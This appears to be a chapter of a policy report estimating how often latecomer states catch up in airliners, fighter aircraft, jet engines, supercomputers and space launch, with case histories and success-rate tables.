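Concorde failed commercially. The British and French governments expected to spend about £150 million to £170 million on development and spent more than £1 billion. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but almost all of them dropped out. Fuel prices had risen steeply, many countries banned supersonic flight over land, and each Concorde had only about 100 seats with which to earn back its costs. Only 14 entered airline service, all with the two countries' state airlines. British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concordes, but only because the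 government had written off the cost of developing them.

Whether Concorde succeeded depends on the goal, as with Kahneman's textbook. It is also a marginal case of catching up, because no American company had a supersonic airliner to match. It belongs in the count because its sponsors wanted to end the American lead in airliners.

By contrast, a weak fighter can stay in production for decades, because its own country's air force can buy it even if it costs twice as much as a foreign one.

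### Smaller airliners

Several latecomers avoided Boeing's market by building smaller aircraft for short routes. Japan's government and a group of companies set up a joint firm in 1959 to build the YS-11, a 60-seat propeller aircraft with British engines. The firm built 182, but it sold them too cheaply and had little experience supporting customers abroad. It stopped production in the early 1970s with losses of about 36 billion yen, most of which the state bore.

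Mitsubishi tried again in 2008 with a regional jet, later renamed the SpaceJet. The project cost about a trillion yen, of which the state contributed roughly 50 billion. The jet flew in 2015, but Mitsubishi had little experience of proving to American regulators that a new airliner was safe, and had to redesign parts such as the wiring. It postponed the first delivery six times and cancelled the project in 2023 without delivering a single jet.

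Indonesia's N250, a propeller aircraft launched in 1989, depended on the political influence of B. J. Habibie, the minister who ran the state manufacturer. President Suharto lent the project about $185 million from a fund for replanting forests. Two prototypes had flown before the Asian financial crisis reached Indonesia. In January 1998 the International Monetary Fund required Indonesia to end state support as a condition of its rescue loans, and the manufacturer never sold an N250.

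In 2003, Russia's government chose Sukhoi to build the Superjet. Sukhoi developed it with Western suppliers, including a French partner on the engine, and built more than 200, most of which went to Russian operators. The main foreign customers gave the aircraft up because spare parts and engine repairs took too long. In 2015, the state had to put in about 100 billion roubles to rescue the business. The Superjet had already failed as an export when Western sanctions cut off parts in 2022. Russia is now developing a version with domestic systems and engines.

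Embraer did much better. Brazil's military government founded it in 1969 to build a small propeller aircraft for domestic routes. The company nearly went bankrupt around 1990, and the state took over hundreds of millions of dollars of its debt before privatising it in 1994. Its first regional jet entered service two years later. The government provided cheap export credit, and by about 2000 Embraer had caught up with Bombardier of Canada, the leader in regional jets. Embraer has since sold roughly 3,000 of them. Bombardier sold the last of its airliner business in 2020.

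Embraer chose a smaller market, but the YS-11, the N250, the Superjet and the SpaceJet aimed at much the same one without success, so the choice of market alone does not explain why Embraer succeeded. Embraer differed from them partly in how gradually it advanced. It had sold hundreds of simple aircraft and learnt to support foreign customers before it attempted a jet, while Mitsubishi went straight to a modern one.

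### China's two large airliners

China first tried to build a large airliner in 1970. The plane, the Y-10, resembled the Boeing 707 and used American engines that China had bought as spares for its own 707s. By the time it flew in 1980, the state had spent most of the project's budget of roughly 540 million yuan. China's airline didn't want it, and by the mid-1980s the government had stopped funding it and turned to assembling American airliners in Shanghai.

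The second attempt began in 2008, when the government founded the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC). Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state-related support. Its C919 competes with the A320 and the Boeing 737. Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026) reports that COMAC had delivered 43 C919s by the end of September 2026, including 11 that year, and that each makes 3.2 flights a day on average, compared with 3.7 for the A320. That flight rate suggests the aircraft works reasonably well in daily use.

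COMAC's problem is building enough C919s. It delivered 15 in 2025, against an original target of 75, according to ch-aviation. Airbus delivered about 600 A320-family aircraft that year. In 2026, COMAC went nearly two months without a delivery before handing over its 44th C919 on 26 November. Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of South China Morning Post reporting, quotes a forecast of about 15 deliveries for the whole year, against a target of 28. Reaching even 15 would require three more in December. Chinese airlines and leasing companies have ordered more than 1,000 C919s, which would take over 60 years to deliver at about 15 a year.

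The main bottleneck is the engine. The C919 uses the LEAP-1C from CFM International, a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran. The United States suspended export licences for the engine in May 2025 and restored them in July, according to AirInsight's *COMAC C919 Ambition Meets Industrial Reality*. A source told the South China Morning Post that COMAC now has to apply for each engine separately, and that a growing number of finished airframes are parked at its Shanghai plant without engines. The American government is also limiting supplies of other parts so that COMAC can't stockpile them, according to a Reuters report summarised in Mint's *US has Boeing parts, China has rare earth minerals*.

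COMAC also lacks skilled workers, and it missed its targets even when engines were available, so denial isn't the only cause. But denial lets the United States hold the programme back until China has its own engine. China is testing one, the CJ-1000A, which ch-aviation describes as close to final certification. The C919 also needs approval from Western regulators before it can compete in most foreign markets, and in 2025 the European regulator expected approval to take another three to six years.

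### Fighters with borrowed engines

COMAC's reliance on foreign engines is usual for a latecomer. Counting the fighters below, 16 of 17 aircraft programmes first flew with engines that foreign companies had designed or helped to design, and the exception was Concorde. Airbus and Boeing also buy their engines, so doing so is a sign of weakness only when the supplier's government can block the sale.

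India hired the German designer Kurt Tank in 1956 to create a fighter, the Marut, that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The airframe was good, but India declined to pay for developing a more powerful British engine and couldn't find a substitute. It tried one that Egypt was developing for its own fighter, the HA-300, but Egypt cancelled both in 1969. With the weaker engines India had, the Marut could barely reach the speed of sound. India built 147 and retired them in the 1980s.

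India started again in 1983 with the Tejas, a light fighter, and in 1989 approved an Indian engine for it, the Kaveri. The Kaveri was too heavy and produced too little thrust. By 2008, when India separated the two projects, the engine's budget had grown several times over. The Tejas entered squadron service with a GE engine in 2016, 33 years after the project began. Late engine deliveries then delayed the improved version that India ordered in 2021.

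Israel's Lavi fighter, which had an American engine and was funded mostly by the United States, flew well at the end of 1986. But its cost threatened to crowd out other defence spending, and the United States didn't want to finance a competitor to its own F-16. The Israeli cabinet cancelled the Lavi in August 1987 by 12 votes to 11 and bought more F-16s. Taiwan launched its own fighter programme in 1982 because the United States wouldn't sell it a modern fighter. In 1992 the United States agreed to sell it 150 F-16s, and Taiwan cut its order for the domestic fighter from about 250 to 130. In both cases the offer of a good foreign aircraft weakened the domestic programme, so selling a technology to a latecomer can discourage it from developing its own as much as refusing to sell can.

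South Korea's KF-21 program has gone more smoothly. The government approved full development in 2015, with a budget of about 8 trillion won. The United States refused to share several key technologies, including the radar, and South Korean companies developed their own. The KF-21 first flew in 2022, and the air force was due to receive its first aircraft in the second half of 2026. The KF-21's engines are GE designs assembled in South Korea.

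### Why engines are harder

A modern jet engine, or turbofan, compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a turbine, which drives the compressor and a large fan at the front. The gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal of metal and pass cooling air through tiny channels inside it. A latecomer can't learn from examining a finished blade how it was made or how to make thousands of reliable ones.

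France became a leading maker of airliner engines by sharing the work with an American company. Snecma, a state-owned maker of military engines, wanted to enter the airliner market and chose GE as its partner in 1971. GE planned to supply the core, the hottest and most difficult part, from an engine for an American bomber, but the US government refused the export licence. President Nixon relented in 1973 on condition that GE built the cores in the United States. The resulting engine, the CFM56, became the best-selling airliner engine in the world, and the LEAP is its successor. France therefore has half of a leading engine business, but supplying engines for the C919 still depends on American licences.

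Japan also began developing a national airliner engine in 1971. The engine worked on a research aircraft, but no airliner used it. Japanese companies instead took a 23% share in an international project to build an engine for the A320, and they remained junior partners.

### Whether complexity prevents copying

Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) uses China's difficulty with engines as part of its evidence against the idea that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what others paid to invent. They argue that copying is cheap only if the imitator can quickly acquire the skills and facilities to use foreign knowledge, and if that knowledge spreads easily. They say growing complexity has undermined both conditions.

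A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. More parts create more ways for parts to interfere with each other: 300 parts form about 45,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Three screws protruding less than an eighth of an inch from the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to avoid radar.

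Much of the knowledge needed to solve such problems is tacit, meaning that people gain it through experience and can't fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli give the example of Fogbank, a material in US nuclear warheads that the United States forgot how to make. The records were thin and most of the experts had left, so making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. A foreign imitator with stolen blueprints would face a similar problem. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so recruiting a few of them wouldn't transfer the whole design either.

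Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rivalries. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and within three to five years Germany had comparable ships. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets. China had far more help copying the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs, and it examined the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet the J-20, which entered service in 2017 after about 20 years of work, was still easier to detect than the F-22 and had weaker engines.

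They also say that imitation saved China only 14% to 20% of the cost of each aircraft. But the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16% to 30%. Neither range includes development costs, where an imitator would expect to save most.

The Gillis' theory also has to explain why Japan's excellent electronics and decades of American cooperation did not produce a better fighter. The Gillis quote the political scientist Stephen Brooks, who called Japan's F-2 no better than the American F-16C on which Japan had based it, and at least twice as expensive.

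#### Objections

Robert Farley, a specialist in military affairs, disputed the comparison with battleships in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He wrote that the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology and that Japan and the United States had the idea first but built more slowly. He thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel, and China has mastered those more easily than stealth. Cruise missiles and nuclear weapons also spread when governments decide to build them. He also wrote that Gilli and Gilli neglected export controls and the legitimate arms trade, which may transfer skills better than spying.

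In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli answered a related objection, that China was at least ahead of every country except the United States. They replied that second place may be worth little when a small defect lets an enemy radar find the aircraft. They also noted that stealth had spread slowly, even though a Soviet physicist had published the theory in 1962.

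Farley's objection about the Dreadnought is persuasive, but the two cases differ in more than complexity. Germany had been building modern warships for over a decade and led Britain in some kinds of steel and chemistry. China was still producing Soviet fighter designs from the 1950s and 1960s when it started trying to catch up. A country that begins further behind should take longer to catch up even if the technology is no harder to copy. Two main cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of starting further behind.

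#### Chinese fighters since 2019

China's engines have improved faster than the article suggested. It cited experts who thought China was unlikely to soon close a gap of one or two generations, and noted that China had put Russian engines back into J-20s for a 2018 air show. *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) reports that China displayed a J-20 with domestic engines at the same show in 2021. An improved model, the J-20A, appeared in 2025, and *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the fleet is growing quickly.

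Newer versions of the J-10, J-16 and J-35 fighters also use Chinese engines. UA.News' *China reportedly begins equipping carrier-based fighters with domestic engines* reports that the latest version of the carrier-based J-15 has probably switched too. Gilli and Gilli had described the J-15 as a failure that China wanted to replace, but a J-15 photographed in late 2026 may have been the 81st of its version.

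The J-20A is supposed to have a new engine, the WS-15. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* (2026) claims the engine is in mass production and gives its thrust as 180 to 185 kilonewtons, against 156 for the F-22's engine and 191 for the F-35's. Nobody has independently confirmed the WS-15 figures, and thrust is a poor guide to how long an engine lasts. Outsiders also can't measure the J-20's stealth or test its software.

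These aircraft weaken the claim that American fighters would remain largely unrivalled, but they don't show that China found a shortcut. China began developing its first modern fighter engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s, and early engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian engine they replaced. The J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22. So far, Gilli and Gilli have been right that China couldn't catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and they never said it was bound to fail.

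China can build an engine for a stealth fighter but not yet for an airliner, because commercial requirements are stricter. An airline needs an engine that runs for ten thousand hours or more between major overhauls, and regulators must approve it before it enters service. Air forces can accept engines that need frequent repairs and burn more fuel.

### The success rates

An aircraft counts as a threshold success if it enters regular service with an airline or air force, even with a foreign engine. An engine counts if it powers such an aircraft. Frontier success means lasting parity in sales for an airliner or civil engine, and in performance for a fighter or its engine. The ranges are 90% intervals under Laplace's assumption.

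| Goal | Threshold success | Frontier success, finished programmes | Rule of succession | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 6 of 9 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 30% | 10% to 55% |
| Fighter | 5 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 13% | 1% to 35% |
| Engine | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 33% | 8% to 66% |

Counting the C919 would move the airliner rate to 33% if it succeeds and 22% if it fails. Adding two European failures of the 1970s instead, France's Mercure and West Germany's VFW 614, would lower the rate to 20%. Leaving out voluntary stops, as the negotiator does, gives rates of two in seven for airliners, none in four for fighters and one in three for engines.

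The fighter rate probably understates latecomers' ability to catch up, because India and Taiwan wanted an adequate fighter more than the best one. It would rise to one in seven if China's J-20 counted as equal to the American fighters. The engine rate depends entirely on whether France's CFM56 counts as a success, given that it uses GE's core. If it doesn't count, no finished programme has reached the frontier, and the rule of succession gives a rate of 17%.

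| State or group | Start | Outcome at the frontier | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airliners** | | | |
| Japan (YS-11) | 1959 | Failed | 15 |
| Britain and France (Concorde) | 1962 | Failed commercially | 14 to first service |
| Brazil (Embraer) | 1969 | Reached, in regional jets | About 31 |
| France, West Germany and partners (Airbus) | 1970 | Reached | 33 |
| China (Y-10) | 1970 | Stopped by choice | About 15 |
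| Indonesia (N250) | 1989 | Ended by others' action | 9 |
| Russia (Superjet) | 2003 | Failed | 19 |
| Japan (SpaceJet) | 2008 | Failed | 15 |
| China (C919) | 2008 | Open | 18 by 2026 |
| **Fighters** | | | |
| India (Marut) | 1956 | Failed | About 11 to squadron service |
| Egypt (HA-300) | About 1960 | Stopped by choice | 9 |
| Israel (Lavi) | 1980 | Stopped by choice | 7 |
| Taiwan (Ching-kuo) | 1982 | Failed | About 12 to service |
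| India (Tejas) | 1983 | Failed | 33 to squadron service |
| Japan (F-2) | 1987 | Failed | 13 to service |
| China (J-20) | Late 1990s | Open | Nearly 30 by 2026 |
| South Korea (KF-21) | 2015 | Open | 11 by 2026 |
| **Engines** | | | |
| Egypt (E-300) | About 1960 | Stopped by choice | 9 |
| France (CFM56, with GE) | 1971 | Reached, jointly | About 15 |
| Japan (FJR710) | 1971 | Failed | 12 |
| China (fighter engines) | Mid-1980s | Open | About 40 by 2026 |
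| India (Kaveri) | 1989 | Failed | 19 |
| China (CJ-1000A) | About 2009 | Open | About 17 by 2026 |

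## Supercomputers

A government that wants the world's fastest supercomputer has to build only one machine and can be its only customer. This is easier than taking the lead in chips or airliners, where a firm has to outsell established rivals. Japan and China have each taken first place several times, with China initially using American processors and later its own. In a tally of well-documented cases, three of seven finished programmes held first place for at least two years.

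### How the TOP500 ranks machines

Since 1993, a small group of American and German researchers has published the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, every June and November. Owners run a test called Linpack, which measures how long a machine takes to solve a very large set of linear equations. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ calculations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives the machine's speed. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The current leader, China's LineShine, runs at 2.198 exaflops. It solved about 37.6 million equations, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), which takes about four and a half hours at that speed.

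The speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 16 months on average between November 1993 and June 2026, but the last doubling took four years. The record LineShine had to beat was therefore rising more slowly than it had been for earlier challengers.

Linpack tests only one kind of calculation, which keeps the processors busy almost all the time. Many scientific programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and a second test, HPCG, is closer to those programs. LineShine reaches 22 petaflops on HPCG, 1% of its Linpack speed, though no other listed machine is faster.

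The list also leaves out machines that their owners don't submit. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, or in 2023, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit. Outsiders learned of two Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, mainly from scientific papers. OceanLight was running in 2021 and probably reached an exaflop about a year before the American machine Frontier, the first on the list to do so.

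China had 228 systems on the TOP500 list in November 2019 but only 18 in November 2026, compared with 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Much of that fall is probably due to secrecy, so the count is now a poor measure of China's computing power.

### Japan built its own processors

MITI, the ministry behind Japan's VLSI project, started a supercomputer research project in 1981. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC were soon selling machines with vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. In November 1993 Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel, which simulated airflow for Japan's aerospace laboratory, took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Japanese machines led six of the seven lists from November 1993 through November 1996.

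Japan did not win the American market even when it had the fastest supercomputers. NEC beat the American company Cray to a contract with a US weather research centre in 1996, and the next year the United States put a 454% duty on NEC's supercomputers.

NEC's Earth Simulator, a climate-modelling machine, took first place in 2002 with about five times the speed of the best American machine. IBM overtook it in 2004, and Japan didn't lead again until the K computer in 2011. In 2009 a government budget panel had asked why Japan couldn't settle for second place and recommended freezing the K project, but the government kept it going after scientists protested. K's successor, Fugaku, led from 2020 to 2022. Fujitsu designed Fugaku's processors, but TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan, so "domestic" here refers to where a processor was designed.

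### China bought processors first

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) took a faster route. Its Tianhe-1A, which reached first place in 2010, combined thousands of Intel and Nvidia chips with a network that NUDT had designed itself. Tianhe-2, which also used Intel chips, led for three years. In 2016 it was replaced by Sunway TaihuLight, which a different Chinese team had built with Chinese ShenWei processors.

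| Machine | In first place | Approximate cost | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical Wind Tunnel (Japan) | 1993–94 and 1994–96, about two years in all | – | Fujitsu |
| Earth Simulator (Japan) | June 2002 to November 2004 | 60 billion yen | NEC |
| Tianhe-1A (China) | November 2010 to June 2011 | $88 million | Intel and Nvidia |
| K computer (Japan) | June 2011 to June 2012 | 110 billion yen | Fujitsu |
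| Tianhe-2 (China) | June 2013 to June 2016 | 2.4 billion yuan ($390 million) | Intel |
| TaihuLight (China) | June 2016 to June 2018 | 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million) | ShenWei |
| Fugaku (Japan) | June 2020 to May 2022 | 130 billion yen | Fujitsu, made by TSMC |
| LineShine (China) | Since June 2026 | – | LX2, a Chinese design |

The K computer cost roughly 16 times as much as Tianhe-1A at the exchange rates of the time and was about four times as fast. Part of the cost difference is accounting, because K's budget included the development of its processor. Tianhe-1A used Intel and Nvidia processors, and its buyers paid only a small share of the development costs because those companies had millions of other customers.

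TaihuLight's reported cost of 1.8 billion yuan was lower than Tianhe-2's even though its processors were Chinese, which makes it look like an exception. Data Center Dynamics reported that this sum covered the building, hardware, research and software, and that the national, provincial and city governments shared the cost. The full cost was probably higher, because a separate national programme also supported the ShenWei chip.

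### What the 2015 denial did

In February 2015 the United States put NUDT and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell them American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) justified the listing on the grounds that NUDT had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American parts, and that the US government believed China used both machines for nuclear weapons work. Under the rule, the government would consider each application on its merits, but Intel didn't get a licence for the chips NUDT wanted for an upgrade of Tianhe-2.

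The refusal probably delayed NUDT's upgrade of Tianhe-2 by two or three years. *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016) reports that many people had expected the upgrade to take Tianhe-2 to around 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight was ready. Instead, NUDT had to develop its own accelerator, a chip that speeds up the heaviest calculations. The upgraded Tianhe-2 didn't appear on the list until June 2018, with a theoretical peak of about 100 petaflops and a Linpack speed of 61 petaflops. It still used Intel's main processors.

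China kept first place after the embargo because TaihuLight took the top spot in June 2016 at 93 petaflops. That was only 16 months later, too little time to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, so TaihuLight is poor evidence that the embargo backfired. An earlier ShenWei chip had already powered a Chinese machine in 2011. Feldman concluded that the embargo probably hadn't changed TaihuLight's schedule.

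The years after 2016 are better evidence that denying China American chips made it replace them faster. In a September 2016 talk, *International HPC Activities*, Dongarra summed up China's response as "Anything but from the US" and reported that the country's planned exascale machine would use no American chips. He described three Chinese teams working separately. One, Sugon, was turning to processors with technology from the American company AMD, so the break with American suppliers was far from complete.

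NUDT also got around the rule by buying American goods under another name and at four new addresses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which added Sugon to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) later added the designer of TaihuLight's processor and the Shenzhen centre that now houses LineShine. Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023.

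Without the denial, Chinese centres would probably have kept buying American chips. In November 2015, 108 of the 109 Chinese systems on the TOP500 used them. The denial gave Chinese chip designers guaranteed customers and a strong case for public funding. But ShenWei had already been developing processors for about a decade, so its record doesn't show that denial can start a successful programme from nothing.

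France tried to create a national computer industry and failed. In the mid-1960s the United States held up the sale of a powerful computer for French nuclear weapons research. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with a programme called the Plan Calcul. The company at its centre never became competitive, and the government merged it into a partly American-owned firm ten years later.

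### Soviet, Indian and European machines

The Soviet Union had a respectable computer in the late 1960s, the BESM-6, though it was slower than the best American one. The leadership then put most of the industry to work copying IBM's commercial computers. A smaller effort, the Elbrus line, began around 1970 and produced machines for missile defence. Elbrus-2, ready in the mid-1980s, was still slower at scientific calculations than the American Cray-1 of 1976. Its designers had some original ideas, but they had to use unreliable Soviet chips, and Western export restrictions kept them from buying better ones. Its successor, Elbrus-3, never went into production.

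India could buy better chips. In the 1980s the United States sold it a Cray for weather forecasting but refused to sell it a more powerful model. In 1988 the Indian government founded a research centre and gave it three years and about 300 million rupees (roughly $20 million) to build a substitute. The centre finished the PARAM 8000 on schedule in 1991 by linking many British processors, and it sold a few machines abroad. India had replaced the machine it couldn't buy, but it still depended on imported processors. Later PARAMs used American processors, and none came close to being the world's fastest supercomputer.

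West Germany had a similar experience with Suprenum, a state-funded project that ran from 1985 to 1990. Its machine used American processors and was fast for its type, but it sold poorly.

Europe's current effort began in 2018, when the European Union and its partners set up EuroHPC, a joint body to fund supercomputers. Its JUPITER machine in Germany has a budget of about €500 million, including running costs. In November 2025 JUPITER reached exactly one exaflop and became the first exascale system outside the United States on the TOP500 list (TOP500, *November 2025*, 2025). It ranked fourth then and fifth a year later.

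The French company Eviden built JUPITER around Nvidia processors. A smaller section was supposed to use Rhea, a processor that another French company was designing with European funding, but Rhea was years late. If JUPITER had depended on Rhea, Europe would have missed the exascale mark in 2025. A future American export ban would hurt Europe far more than it would now hurt China.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

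Japan's vector machines improved on a proven design, but in 1982 MITI also backed a radically different one. Its Fifth Generation project brought together eight electronics companies to develop computers that could reason, understand ordinary language and translate between languages. The machines would use logic programming to draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, with the work divided among up to a thousand processors. The target was 100 million to a billion logical steps per second, thousands of times more than computers of the time could perform.

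The announcement alarmed other governments. The United States, Britain and the European Community started large computing programmes, partly in response. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum co-wrote a popular book in 1983 warning that Japan might take over the industry.

MITI spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) over ten years. The project built several working prototypes, the largest with 512 processors, and they reached the lower end of the speed target. But hardly anyone outside the project used them. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they could run the same kind of program nearly as well for much less money, and most programmers never adopted logic programming. The project also dropped or scaled back its work on language. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone.

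Later assessments mostly agree on the facts but weigh them differently. An American expert panel led by Feigenbaum concluded that the project met its goals for parallel computing but did little to advance artificial intelligence. The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, complained that outsiders had exaggerated its aims and then blamed it for missing them. The project also trained researchers, a real benefit that its defenders cite, but Japan could have trained them on a design that companies wanted.

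Japan's Fifth Generation project failed for a different reason than the Soviet machines did. Its engineers largely built what they had promised, but the plan fixed the design for a decade while the rest of the industry went in another direction. A latecomer that copies the leader has the advantage of knowing that the design works.

### What first place is worth

A state can reach the top of the supercomputer rankings by buying foreign parts while they are for sale, as China did through NUDT. Its position then depends on the supplier's government, and Tianhe-2's cancelled upgrade shows how quickly that can change.

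LineShine is much closer to independence, since its processor, network and operating system are all Chinese. But according to Dongarra's report, LineShine's owners haven't named the processor's manufacturer or manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware considers SMIC's 7 nm process the obvious candidate, because Chinese designers can't use TSMC's factories or EUV machines for such a chip.

A supercomputer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which a phone can't do. TaihuLight's processor used a 28 nm process when the leading chipmakers were at least two generations ahead. LineShine uses about 45,000 processors and is 22% faster than El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the TOP500 list, but draws 42% more power. A government that wants first place can pay for the extra electricity, so leading the list doesn't show that China has caught up in chips.

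First place is also weak evidence that a country leads in putting supercomputers to use. TaihuLight was three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on Linpack but slower on HPCG. Existing programs ran poorly on it until programmers rewrote them. Dongarra reported that ten people had worked on one atmospheric model, whose code grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000. Still, Feldman quotes Dongarra's verdict that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine", and Dongarra counted 35 programs running on it within months, six of them on the entire machine.

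LineShine has done better on HPCG, but it is weaker at the less precise arithmetic that AI mostly uses. It ranks fourth on a test of such arithmetic, at 7.9 exaflops compared with El Capitan's 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The companies with the largest AI training clusters mostly don't submit them to the TOP500 list. A policy researcher told Reuters that LineShine wouldn't be in the top five if they did.

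That may also explain why the list has nearly stopped changing. The November 2026 list had the same top ten as June's and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the low turnover to AI data centres taking most of the new hardware. China regained first place partly because the strongest American buyers were competing in AI instead.

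### The success rates

For supercomputers, threshold success means a machine that people other than its developers use regularly. Frontier success means a total of at least two years in first place or, before 1993, a machine that matched the fastest American ones.

| Processors | Threshold success, finished programmes | Frontier success, finished programmes | Rule of succession | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
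| Imported | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 40% | 10% to 75% |
| Domestic | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 50% | 19% to 81% |

These samples are far too small to show that domestic processors improve a state's chances. All three successes came from Japan and China, which could both pay for repeated attempts. Adding France's Plan Calcul, which aimed more at commercial computers than at supercomputers, would lower the domestic rate to two in five. The negotiator's rates are the same as the finance ministry's, because no government on the list stopped a programme it could have continued.

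The two successes with domestic processors also depend on using Linpack as the measure. If a machine had to lead on HPCG as well, TaihuLight wouldn't count, and China's domestic programme would still be an open case, with LineShine only five months into its lead. LineShine may not strictly belong to a state programme either, since Tom's Hardware mentions reports that it had no public funding.

**Programmes with imported processors**

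| State or group | Start | Outcome at the frontier | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany (Suprenum) | 1985 | Failed | 5 |
| India (PARAM) | 1988 | Failed | 3 to first machine |
| China (Tianhe) | About 2006 | Reached | 4 to first place |
| Europe (JUPITER) | 2018 | Open | 8 by 2026 |

**Programmes with domestic processors**

| State or group | Start | Outcome at the frontier | Years taken |
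|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (Elbrus) | About 1970 | Failed | About 21 |
| Japan (vector machines and successors) | 1981 | Reached | 12 to first place |
| Japan (Fifth Generation) | 1982 | Failed | 10 |
| China (ShenWei) | About 2006 | Reached | 10 to first place |
| Europe (Rhea) | 2018 | Open | 8 by 2026 |

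## Space launch

A government can aim to put one satellite in orbit on its own rocket, or to match the country that launches most cheaply and most often. Both goals need much the same engines, tanks and guidance, but only the second gets harder as the leader improves. In a tally of documented cases, ten of 16 finished latecomer programmes reached orbit. None has matched SpaceX, the American company that has been landing and reusing its boosters, the large first stages that lift a rocket off the ground, since the mid-2010s.

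### The states that reached orbit

A satellite in low orbit travels at almost 8 km a second. Drag and gravity slow a rocket on the way up, so it has to be able to gain about 9.4 km/s in total. The rocket equation gives the speed gained as

exhaust speed × ln(mass at lift-off / mass when the fuel runs out)

A one-piece rocket burning simpler fuels, which typically have an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, would have to be about 96% fuel to reach orbit, leaving almost nothing for the structure and the satellite. Designers therefore stack two or more stages and drop each one once empty. Every stage has to ignite and separate correctly, so first attempts often fail.

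The Soviet Union and the United States both decided in the summer of 1955 to launch a satellite. The Soviet Union succeeded in October 1957 and the United States in early 1958. Neither was catching up with anyone, so the base rate excludes them.

France, the first latecomer, approved its Diamant rocket in 1961 and reached orbit in 1965. Japan lost four rockets in a row between 1966 and 1969 and succeeded with the fifth in February 1970, two months before China. India's first launch failed in 1979 and its second succeeded in 1980. Israel followed in 1988 and Iran in 2009. North Korea reached orbit in December 2012, after failures in 1998, 2009 and earlier in 2012. The median latecomer took about six years from starting its program to reaching orbit, although some start dates are approximate.

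Some longer lists include Italy, which led the development of the European rocket Vega, although Vega also relied on French and Ukrainian engine makers. New Zealand and Germany appear because private companies built rockets there, Rocket Lab in 2018 and Isar Aerospace in September 2026. Neither country had a state programme for a national launcher, though Isar had support from the European Space Agency (ESA).

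#### Britain's cancelled success

Britain is harder to code. It began developing a small rocket, Black Arrow, in 1964. In July 1971 the government told Parliament it was cancelling the project, because American rockets could launch British satellites more cheaply. One finished rocket was already on its way to the test range in Australia, and the engineers got permission to fly it. On 28 October it put a satellite called Prospero into orbit, the only one Britain has launched on its own rocket.

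That single launch is enough to count as a threshold success, but the government had already decided to stop, whatever the result of the last flight. Coding Britain as "stopped by choice" would lower the success rate from ten in 16 to nine in 16, or 56%. "Reached" is the better code for a negotiator who wants to know what Britain could do. A finance ministry would learn more from the cancellation, since Britain paid for seven years of work and got one small satellite.

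### The programmes that never got there

Europe's first joint launch programme failed mainly because nobody was in charge of the whole rocket. In 1962 seven countries signed up to the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a rocket called Europa. Britain built the first stage from a cancelled missile, France built the second and West Germany the third, each under its own national management. The British stage worked well, but all four attempts to reach orbit between 1968 and 1971 failed, and the governments abandoned the rocket in 1973.

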